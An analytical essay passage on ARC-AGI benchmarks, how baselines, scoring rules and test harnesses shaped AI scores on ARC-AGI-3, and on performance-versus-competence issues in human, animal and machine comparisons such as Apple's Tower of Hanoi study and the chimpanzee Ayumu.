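ARC Prize's best argument for the series is that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to identify the moment in late 2024 when AI "moved beyond pure memorization". The new systems were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 supports this argument. GPT-4.5, a very large language model without this kind of reasoning, scored 10.3%, while an early version of o3 had scored 76% a few months before. If knowledge and size had been enough, GPT-4.5 should have done much better.

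The claim to have found the exact moment is too strong. ARC Prize had already published results for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 also varied widely, from 15.8% for DeepSeek's R1 to 35% for o3-mini and about 50% for o1-pro. The 2024 contest winner beat all three with a specialised system, so a score of 50% alone would not have shown which kind of system earned it. The test was more informative about general-purpose models, which were not built mainly to solve grid puzzles.

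Later events support the view that these models had become better at reasoning, not only at ARC. By the end of 2026, a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and practice on coloured grids can't explain that. Better reasoning is probably the main reason that general-purpose models' ARC scores rose, although practice and shortcuts also contributed. This conclusion doesn't apply to specialised contest entries, because nothing outside ARC shows that they reason well.

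ARC-AGI-1 was a better indicator that AI had changed than ARC-AGI-2 was of how far AI still had to go. In May 2025, no leading model had scored above 5% on ARC-AGI-2, and the average person's 60% seemed a long way off. Six months later, Poetiq's system had reached 54%.

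## ARC-AGI-3: how the baseline, the scoring rule and the test software set the size of the gap

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grid puzzles with small video games. Within six months the best AI score on its private games rose from under 1% to 99.9%. Part of that rise came from better models and part from different software around them. The gap between human and AI scores also depended on which people ARC Prize used as the baseline and how it turned their play into a score.

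### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The prompt for AI models contains little more than the information that they are playing a game and an instruction to try to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

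ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game as a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys to see what happens, work out the rules from the results, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. The older ARC puzzles supplied all the evidence in their examples, but here the player has to find it.

Like the puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, such as basic ideas about objects and space. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". Each game begins with an easy level, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

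ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its annual contest. The public games are easier for both people and AI, and the private ones are deliberately unlike them, so scores on different sets can't be compared directly.

*ARC-AGI-3* excludes games that random play could win too often or that too few people could finish. Unlike adversarial filtering, it does not exclude games because a language model won them. The process still selected somewhat for AI weakness, because ARC Prize released early versions in 2025 and used AI results on them to guide the design.

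### The human testers

ARC Prize recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid each person $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Participants could attempt each game only once, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

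As with ARC-AGI-2, this rule guarantees a human score of 100% but doesn't measure how often any one person succeeds. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 finished games in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. People would probably finish a smaller share of the private games, which are harder.

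ARC Prize also excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, and counted a play as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. Excluding people who weren't trying is reasonable in a test of ability. But the second rule means that someone who was baffled and gave up within 30 actions would not count as a failure.

### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI finishes it in a actions, then, leaving aside a cap explained below,

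level score = (h / a)².

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring, an AI that needed twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous to systems that proceed by trial and error. Squaring widens the measured gap for any AI that needs more actions than the baseline to finish a level.

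In practice, the AI that needs 100 actions would score zero. Testing a model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops it on each level after five times the human number of actions, or 50 in this example. A finished level therefore scores at least (1/5)², or 4%, and a solution that needs more actions counts as a failure.

ARC Prize then averages the level scores in each game, weighting each level by its number. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. An AI scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, if it matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck. A second AI scores 25% if it finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each. Someone who cared mainly about finishing would rank the second AI higher.

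*ARC-AGI-3* limits the credit an AI gets for beating the baseline. Its text caps the score for a level at 115%, but the printed formula squares 1.15, which would allow about 132%. A second cap limits the score for a game to the weighted share of levels finished, so no total can exceed 100%. The caps stop a lucky two-move shortcut on one level from making up for failures on others, but they also prevent the score from showing how far an AI has surpassed the baseline.

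### From the second-best player to the median

The choice of baseline can affect the score as much as the AI's play does. An AI that takes 16 actions scores 25% against a baseline of 8 and 56% against a baseline of 12.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten testers. ARC Prize then found at least one level where a player who made an unlucky early choice could no longer match the best result, however well they played afterwards. In April 2026, it moved the baseline to the median player on each level. It also raised the maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%, because some people had beaten the baseline by a wide margin on almost every level and still lost points for a single poor one.

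The new baseline is still better than the typical tester's result, because the median includes only people who finished the level. If six of ten testers finish, the baseline is the fourth-best result. If only two or three finish, it is the second-best, as before.

ARC Prize put the effect of the changes at about half a percentage point. The AI scores barely moved because the models were failing nearly all the levels, and a failed level scores zero whatever the baseline is.

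### "Humans score 100%"

*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The first is the share of games that at least two people finished. The second is the efficiency of one model, GPT-5.4, compared with the second-best player on each level. The Decoder warned at the time that people and machines were not scored on the same scale.

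A pseudonymous critic in *momom2's Shortform* called the comparison between humans and AI "basically p-hacking" (choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result). The critic argued that the rules guarantee humans a high score, penalize performance below human level and hide performance above it. The critic also objected that ARC Prize had not reported how the average person scores.

The complaint about the average person is a good one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) later used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model scoring near zero is therefore about 48 points behind the average tester, not 100, and the gap would probably be smaller on the harder private games.

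But the scoring rule did not create the gap. The highest score in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* is 0.50%, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Every finished level earns at least 4%, so even if ARC Prize had ignored efficiency and given full credit for each one, the model would have scored no more than 12.5%. The changes ARC Prize made after launch helped the AI models slightly, which also fits poorly with the charge of p-hacking.

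### What the official harness discarded

In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs and traced the failures to three recurring reasoning errors. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

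OpenAI reviewed Sol's attempts and concluded that the official test software caused much of the model's confusion. The software deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also began deleting the oldest part.

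OpenAI then switched on two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. With the same model and games, the average tester's estimated lead fell from about 35 points to about 10.

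ARC Prize had chosen a bare harness because a more elaborate one can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. To show this, it published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also reported that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that hand-made strategies do not carry over to unfamiliar games. But tr87 is not among the three games the paper says the harness builders worked from, so the harness seems to have carried over to one new game but not to another.

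This objection applies to harnesses that contain strategies for the games, whereas OpenAI's two settings only changed how much the model could remember.

### Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and ARC Prize published results from two harnesses the same day. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it, which in Astra's case means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six settings for how much it reasons before replying:

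| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

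OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the higher figure in its summary, saying that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people compared this with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW later acknowledged doing so in its early coverage. The two scores came from different harnesses. Under ARC Prize's own harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, an increase of about 55 points that the adapter doesn't explain.

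TNW also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who accuse AI companies of "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves. Choosing the best of the adapter's six results could have added at most about 3 points, while the choice between harnesses added 37 points. But OpenAI didn't run these tests, and ARC Prize published every result, so readers could see the results missing from the headline.

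### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness partly because it lets people compare models from different companies on equal terms. It also expects a future AGI to manage under these conditions. The Decoder reported that Chollet made a similar argument at launch. He said that ordinary people can work out a new game without special help, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to do the same. Knowing what to write down is arguably part of that ability. Nobody outside the company can read the reasoning that Astra's adapter preserves, which makes it harder to check what the model carries from one move to the next.

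OpenAI argues that the adapter matches how its models are trained and how customers use them. A developer testing what a model can do in practice would leave these features on. The human testers could also remember what they had concluded ten moves earlier, whereas a model under the official harness could carry forward only what it had put in its notes. ARC Prize had said in April that people and AI received identical information, which was true of the instructions but not of what they retained between moves.

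The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, although neither harness reproduces the human conditions exactly. Models in the Standard harness can keep precise written notes, while the human testers had no scratch pad. Astra used its notes well, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and the moves it planned.

Some harnesses do much more than restore memory. One called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run its own programs. For the maze game, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added others for fighting guards and predicting where patrols would move. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. A person with a laptop and time to write programs might also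 do better than the testers in San Francisco.

Even for comparing models with one another, a neutral interface has a cost. If one model depends more than another on its hidden reasoning, deleting that reasoning will hurt it more. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, and its December results, as reported by Faisal, show why this is useful:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
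| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points under the Standard harness and by 2.5 points with the adapters. Most of the gap under the Standard harness seems to come from how well each model performs without its usual memory.

Tufa Labs, an AI research company, won a separate contest on the fully private games with a score of 72.56%. It had also won a small preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%, using a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. That system had no general knowledge, yet it scored far higher than the leading language models did at launch. The games and conditions differed, so the scores can't be compared closely, but a high score on tests of this kind doesn't require broad intelligence.

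### The forecast about action efficiency

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people and AI to keep differing in the number of actions they needed. It thought that even an AI that finished a game might need to explore much more than a person would.

ARC Prize acknowledged that its forecast was wrong for the leading models, though it still holds for systems that search by brute force. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing. Once a leading model has inferred how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

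The result matters for Chollet's theory because ARC Prize had described ARC-AGI-3 as its first formal measure of learning efficiency. By that measure, Astra learned these games more efficiently than the typical person who finished the levels. If the low scores in March were evidence that AI learned badly, this result is evidence that it had begun to learn well, at least in games like these.

Actions are only one of the resources a learner uses. Chollet's formula also counts a system's prior knowledge and its practice before the test, which the number of actions doesn't measure. Astra may have had a great deal of relevant practice in training. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games too, though far fewer than a model could be trained on. Astra was also more expensive, at about $315 per game ($17,332 for all 55) when run at maximum effort with the adapter, compared with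 roughly $13 for a human attempt before bonuses.

### Whether Astra is AGI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He suggested that people might later see this model as the arrival of AGI. He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (NDTV, 2026).

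This was his own opinion. OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The company defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and puzzle games are poor evidence about that. EconoTimes noted in October that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's reason was that the games are a narrow sample of what people deal with. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is rarely true outside a game. ARC Prize also repeated its statement from launch that a near-perfect score would not prove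 AGI.

Broader measures support this caution. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Points on this index aren't percentages, so we can't compare Astra's 4-point gain over Sol directly with the 55-point rise on ARC-AGI-3. But Astra led Fable, its nearest rival, by only 2 points and trailed it on software engineering. TNW also reports that Astra and Sol both scored 61 overall in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, with Astra better in some areas and worse in others.

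These results suggest that the games detected a real improvement in Astra but made it look more general than it was. The low scores in the spring probably also reflected a real weakness but made it look more general than it was. A model that could solve open problems in mathematics scored close to zero on the games, and much of its difficulty disappeared when it was allowed to retain its own reasoning.

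### ARC-AGI-4 and whether the gap can be refuted

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal describes its target as the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not only the use of known ones. After Astra's result, ARC Prize had said it was considering how to test whether AI can improve itself.

If a new gap replaces the old one after every success, what could show that no gap remains? Some of ARC Prize's claims are easy to refute. Astra refuted the claim that AI can't play these games as efficiently as people, along with the forecast about actions. The claim that some task remains that people find easy and AI can't do is much harder to refute, because the next test might always contain such a task.

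In April 2026, ARC Prize published its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September, AI had closed the gap in that dataset, at least with the adapter, and ARC Prize still said that we did not have AGI. These statements are consistent if playing the games well is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Chollet had said at launch that a true AGI would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't imply that whatever solves it is AGI. In that case, a low score can rule out AGI, but a perfect score can't establish it, and new versions of the test won't change that.

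The claim would be easier to test if it came with a limit on the search. For example, ARC Prize could predict that a team of its size could make, in one year, 100 games that at least two in ten untrained people can finish and the best available AI can't. If the team failed, that would be good evidence that the gap had closed for this kind of task. The time each test lasts before AI does well on it is a rough measure of the same thing. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and no general-purpose model did well on it for five years. ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months, if we count the score with the adapter. AI companies now paying more attention to these tests may explain part of the difference, but the shorter time also suggests that tasks of this kind are getting harder to find.

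ARC-AGI-4 may also include tasks that are not easy for people. Most people can invent a game to amuse a child, so a test of small inventions like that could keep the rule that at least two in ten untrained people must succeed. But if the test requires important new scientific ideas, which very few people have ever had, most people will fail it too, and it will no longer measure the gap as ARC Prize originally meant it.

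## Puzzles, nested sentences and a chimpanzee: failures caused by the test conditions

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could keep its own reasoning between moves. Psychologists who study infants and animals also often see failures that may come from the test rather than the mind, so they distinguish performance on a test from competence, the underlying ability. Performance can understate competence, as when a nervous student fails an exam on material she knows, or overstate it, as when a student passes by cheating.

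### Firestone's proposals for fair comparison

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. English speakers know how to put one clause inside another, but they lose track of a sentence with too many nested clauses because they run out of memory. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines had neglected this distinction, and that research on infants and animals shows how to use it.

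Babies seem to expect things to fall. When psychologists put on a puppet show for them, they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one resting on a surface. They can look ignorant of gravity when they drop their toys, but they do this because they have poor control of their hands.

Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because of the shape of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar for combining them. Firestone thinks we can now be more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, because the shape of the vocal tract can't explain Nim's failure.

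He proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines similarly fair. One is to give machines human limitations. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a vision program mistake one object for another, which looks like a deep difference between human and machine vision. One team put a model of the human retina in front of several such programs, then looked for changes that would still make them classify a picture of a cat as a dog. The altered cat looked like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it only briefly.

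Researchers can also test people under the same limitations as machines. A vision program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". It couldn't answer "grey bars on a swirling background" because it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

In other cases, people and programs need to be tested on different materials. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly if the piece is made slightly smaller. One team chose such pieces by testing people, then found that the accuracy of vision programs fell only gradually on them. The team concluded that the programs recognise objects in a fundamentally different way from people. When another team chose pieces by testing the programs, the programs'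 accuracy also dropped suddenly.

One machine failure remained after all three kinds of adjustment. Nine vision networks trained to tell whether two simple shapes were the same performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were simple, the networks chose between the same two answers as people, and blurry vision could not explain why people did better. Firestone accepts this as a real difference in competence, but only for networks of that design.

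### Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment

In June 2025 a team at Apple reported that leading AI models could solve puzzles only up to a certain size. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

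To move n disks, you move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then put the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, five take 31 and eight take 255.

The models had to write out every move, and a single wrong move made the whole answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and let Claude and DeepSeek-R1 write up to 64,000 tokens (fragments of words). Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more disks they solved almost none. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. The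 researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

Shojaee and colleagues did not test people, so their experiment did not measure a gap between human and AI ability. Many people who know the method would probably also make a mistake if they had to write down all 255 moves without disks to look at.

### Lawsen's reply and Apple's answer

Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote and that began to circulate within days of Apple's paper. Its clearest point concerns a puzzle in which actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. Apple included such puzzles, so a model that correctly said they were impossible would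 have scored zero on them.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much a model could write. His first draft assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which would reach the 64,000-token limit at about seven disks, close to where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that models write the list only once. At about 10 tokens per move, eight disks need roughly 2,550 tokens and twelve need about 41,000, so the limit can't explain failures at eight disks. Lawsen then suggested that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and cited one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

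In response, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple revised their paper, removing the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. But they reported that with eight disks the first wrong move usually came after only 40 or 50 moves. A model that makes an illegal move at that point has done more than shorten its answer, so stopping early can't be the main explanation.

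Neither side says much about a simpler explanation, that the models made occasional mistakes. If each move is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 2ⁿ − 1 moves right is p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Disks | Moves | All moves right if p = 99% | All moves right if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |

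Accuracy therefore collapses even if the model is as good at the last move as at the first. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which implies an error on about 0.7% of moves. With nine disks, the same error rate would give a success rate of about 3%, or on average fewer than one success in 25 attempts. Apple reported that the model collapsed at nine disks.

Lawsen criticises a similar formula, applied to tokens, because a model might notice and correct its mistakes. Apple answers that the failures continued when it removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output. This shows that random choice of words wasn't the main cause, but a system with no randomness can still get one move in 150 wrong. Slips don't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, though.

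Lawsen then asked for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. He tried four models, three of which Apple had not tested, and reports very high accuracy with answers under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a reliable figure. The models could at least reproduce the method, but the program is a standard exercise that they had probably seen in training, so the result doesn't show that they could have worked it out.

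Apple defends testing models without tools by comparing it to asking students to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students understand. This is fair if the question is whether a model can reliably carry out hundreds of steps without help. But a student who integrates correctly until a slip on line 200 has still shown that they understand integration. Similarly, the 2025 models seem to have known how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but to have been unreliable at writing out long solutions.

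Apple's shorter puzzles gave better evidence. A river crossing with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude failed it, typically making its first mistake by about the fourth move. A model that errs on 1% of moves would still finish 11 moves about 90% of the time, and the answer is far too short to reach any output limit. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings, so few would have appeared in the models' training data. If so, the failure is real, and it suggests that these models depended on familiar puzzles more than a good general reasoner should.

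Apple also claimed that models couldn't follow a method even when they were given it. Supplying the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, but that may only be because the models already knew it. Apple therefore repeated the experiment with a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers, and again the method didn't help. But this method was to try every legal move and back out of dead ends. Following it would still take a long search, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models could carry out a short list of steps.

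### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", although the nearest noun is "cabinets". Linguists call such sentences nested because one subject and its verb sit between another subject and its verb, and many regard the ability to handle them as a hallmark of human language.

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-2, an early language model. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it considered the right form of the verb more probable than the wrong one. On short sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red", the best version made almost no mistakes. With three more words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", all the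 models fell below chance on the inner verb, "holds", when "man" was singular and the other two nouns were plural. People do better than chance on such sentences, so Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models were worse than people at processing this kind of structure.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes the earlier experiment that produced the human results. In it, 61 psychology students in Milan read 540 Italian sentences over two sessions and pressed a key when they noticed an error. Each session began with 40 practice sentences, and after every sentence the screen showed whether their answer was right. The models were tested in English, without instructions, examples or feedback.

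The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen evened this out by putting a few example sentences in front of each test question. He used two versions of a language model called Chinchilla, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, summarises the results:

| Examples given | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Two | At least as good as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences | Better than people on almost all the nested sentences |
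| Eight | Significantly better than with two | Significantly better than with two |

Lappin adds that two examples contain less information than the instructions the human participants received. Two sentences are also too few to teach English grammar, so they more likely showed the models what kind of text would follow.

Chinchilla is a better model than GPT-2, which might also explain part of the improvement. But size alone was not enough to beat chance on the hardest condition, since GPT-3, which is much larger than GPT-2, had also failed to do so without examples (*Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024).

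Lampinen also looked again at the human data. Even after training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the hardest sentences. If the researchers had tested people the way they tested GPT-2, with one unexplained sentence and no feedback, they might have found little or no human advantage.

The larger model did better than people on the most complex sentences, but this doesn't show that people know less grammar. Lappin attributes the models' advantage to memory, since they have access to everything earlier in the text, while people forget or filter out much of it. Anyone who excuses the models' early failures because of the test conditions should also excuse people who lose track of a sentence with three nested clauses.

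### Ayumu the chimpanzee

In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* that a young chimpanzee had a better memory for numerals than university students. They had taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared in random places for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals behind them. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

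The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too brief for the eyes to move around the screen. The nine students did worse as the time got shorter, and so did Ai, an adult female chimpanzee who scored below the students' average at all three durations. Her son Ayumu did about equally well at all three. At 210 milliseconds he got about 79% right, and no student scored close to that. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared his ability to eidetic imagery, a detailed visual memory that some children have and usually lose as they grow up.

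They wrote that they had tested the two species under "exactly identical conditions". The apparatus was the same, but Ayumu had practised with numerals for more than a year and did ten sessions of the final test, while each student did one. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the task, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. *The Chimp Challenge*, an online version open to anyone, also found that people can do better than the 2007 results suggested.

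Two people's results show that human memory can reach Ayumu's level, but not how many people could reach it or how much practice they would need. The chimpanzees' lead also hasn't completely disappeared. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* tested speed instead of memory. Ayumu and a chimpanzee called Cleo responded in about 0.7 seconds, while human adults took about 1 second with one-digit numerals and 1.5 seconds with two-digit ones. This study again compared trained chimpanzees with untrained people.

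In 2007, a chimpanzee did well at a task that no person had yet been shown to do well. Newspapers and some researchers later said that chimpanzees' working memory equals or exceeds ours, but the 2007 result did not lead researchers to rank chimpanzees above people in intelligence. Matsuzawa was challenging the belief that people are superior "in all cognitive functions", according to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*. His result was good evidence against that belief until people matched the chimpanzee's performance, but it was never evidence about overall intelligence, because everyone already knew that people can do many things chimpanzees can't.

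The result also depends on which memory task is chosen. The University of St Andrews' *New study on chimpanzee working memory* reports the psychologist Christoph Völter's finding that chimpanzees do about as well as seven-year-old children on a task that needs little training.

If general intelligence required matching chimpanzees on every task, Ayumu's score in 2007 would have shown that people lack it. If that conclusion is absurd, one AI failure can't by itself show that AI lacks general intelligence.

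A defender of the ARC puzzles could argue that remembering numerals is a narrow skill, while learning a new rule is central to intelligence. This may well be true, but it needs evidence other than the gap. Chimpanzees led on numerals by a wide margin, and the size of that lead did not show how important the task was.

### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers who study language models apply the distinction between performance and competence in only one direction. These researchers readily say that a high score may not show real ability, but almost never that a low score may hide it. The ConceptARC study discussed earlier is an exception, since it looked for errors in both directions.

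Anthropomorphic bias means attributing human qualities to a machine without good reason. Anthropocentric bias means holding a machine to human standards without good reason, and Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of it. They call the first auxiliary oversight, which is the assumption that whenever a model fails a test of some ability, it must lack that ability. They name three kinds of outside factor that can cause a failure:

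- The test may demand something extra. Researchers can ask a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, or they can check which sentence the model considers more probable. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to answer questions about grammar.
- The model may not have enough computation. One small model had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. It chose "jars" after a few steps of processing and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more.
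- Another process inside the model may interfere. A network trained on a kind of arithmetic had already learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept lowering its score until further training removed them.

The second form, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it succeeds by a method humans don't use. Suppose a model learns a general method of addition that no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf would say that it can add, because the method works on new numbers. A model that had only memorised a table of sums could not add in this sense, since it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Similarly, Ayumu still remembered the numerals even if he did so by picturing them while the students recited them silently.

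Millière and Rathkopf think a machine can have an ability without doing the task the way humans do. One could object that human thought is the only undisputed example we have of thinking in language, so we have to measure models against it. They agree that research has to start from human abilities. But if the definition of an ability includes being made of brain tissue, no experiment could show that a computer has it. French had a similar complaint about the seagull test, which no helicopter could pass.

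Comparisons can also go wrong when they score machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do, a mistake that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". For example, Lampinen found that people had difficulty with the nested sentences on their first attempts, although it had been easy to assume they would not.

### When a failure should count

If every failure can be excused, no failure can show that a system lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to succeed "under ideal conditions", and a defender could always say that the conditions were not yet ideal. Someone could even claim that Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee, had mastered sign language but was never tested properly. Millière and Rathkopf don't go that far. They reject the view that failure always shows a lack of ability, and treat both success and failure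 as evidence that later findings can overturn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes the same position. But neither says at what point failures should no longer be excused.

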